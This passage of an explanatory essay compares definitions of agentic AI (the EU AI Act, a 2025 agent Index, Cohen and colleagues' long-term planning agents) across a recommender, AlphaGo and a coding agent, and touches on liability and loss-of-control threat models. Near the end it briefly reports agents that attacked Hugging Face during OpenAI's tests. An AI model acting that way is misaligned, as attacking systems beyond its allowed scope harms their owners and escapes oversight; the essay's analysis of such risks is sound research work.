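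Raji and Bashir also reviewed 21 peer-reviewed works on the governance of agentic AI and recorded which attributes each discusses. Goal complexity appears in 16, autonomy in 15, adaptability and interaction with the environment in 14 each, learning in 13, and coordination among several agents in 9. Only Bent names temporal coherence, which means behaving consistently over time with the help of memory, although others discuss memory in different terms.

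This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the works surveyed were likely to describe recent software agents. Raji and Bashir searched for phrases such as "agentic AI governance" and then removed 552 papers on autonomous devices, such as cars and drones, and 389 on related technologies, including traditional AI. They also inferred some attributes that a work did not list. The counts reflect what writers on agentic AI emphasise, so they can't establish that older systems lack these attributes.

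Several of the 21 works use "agent" in its legal sense, for someone who acts on behalf of a principal. They disagree about who should pay for harm. The legal scholar Anat Lior wants to hold companies strictly liable and opposes treating AI as a person. Hughes and colleagues favour limited legal personhood, so that agentic systems could enter into contracts. A system could be an agent in this sense while doing very little planning.

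### Three systems under three definitions

None of the three definitions below came with a verdict on all of these systems, so the table applies their wording.

| System | AI system under the EU AI Act | Agent under the 2025 Index | Long-term planning agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed recommender | Yes | No | No if it predicts the next click; arguably yes if it learns from later visits |
| AlphaGo | Yes | No | Yes, if a game counts as a long horizon |
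| Coding agent | Yes | Yes, if it can also do general tasks | Probably, if reinforcement learning trained it for long tasks |

The Act's definition doesn't separate the three systems. The Index separates the coding agent from the older two, which can act without approval but have no write access to a computer and don't adapt to new tasks. AlphaGo also fails the practical test for goal complexity, because it makes no tool calls. That test is easy to apply, but it doesn't measure how far ahead AlphaGo plans.

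Under Cohen and colleagues' definition, AlphaGo is a clearer case than the coding agent, because its engineers designed it to choose moves for their effect on a distant result. Cohen said in 2024 that language models trained with human feedback were technically reinforcement learners, but "not very strong ones", because their ability came mainly from imitation. Developers have since used much more reinforcement learning, so coding agents now fit the definition better. The prohibition would not cover AlphaGo, which can't act outside a game. The definition doesn't specify how long a long horizon is, or whether to count it in moves or years.

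### Different purposes or different views of agency

The definitions in the table differ mostly because they serve different purposes. The Act's definition determines which software the law can cover at all, so it has to be broad. Staufer and colleagues explicitly decline to choose among definitions of agency and select features related to economic and scientific impact. Cohen and colleagues want to prevent one type of catastrophe. A person can accept all three lines without contradiction. AlphaGo can be an AI system, have no place in a list of current products, and belong to a class whose most capable members would be dangerous.

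The Index also leaves out systems that companies use only internally. It would therefore exclude the agents that attacked Hugging Face during OpenAI's tests, however agentic they were.

Cohen and Osogami both want to prevent human extinction, but they disagree about what predicts loss of control. Cohen looks at how developers design and train a system, while Osogami looks at how long it acts without a human. This is a factual dispute that evidence could in principle help to settle.

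Researchers may really disagree about whether generality is part of agency. Chan and colleagues treat the two as separate, while Staufer and colleagues make generality one of their four conditions for agency. They didn't need that condition just to find the products with the widest impact, because they separately require that a product serve general purposes. European law treats generality as a property of models, whether or not they act.

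All three definitions would probably not cover Knight Capital's order-routing software, which only followed hand-written rules. The American rule in that case applied to brokers with access to a market, whatever software they used. A regulator who wants to prevent this sort of loss can limit what a system may do without approval, and doesn't first have to decide whether the system is an agent.
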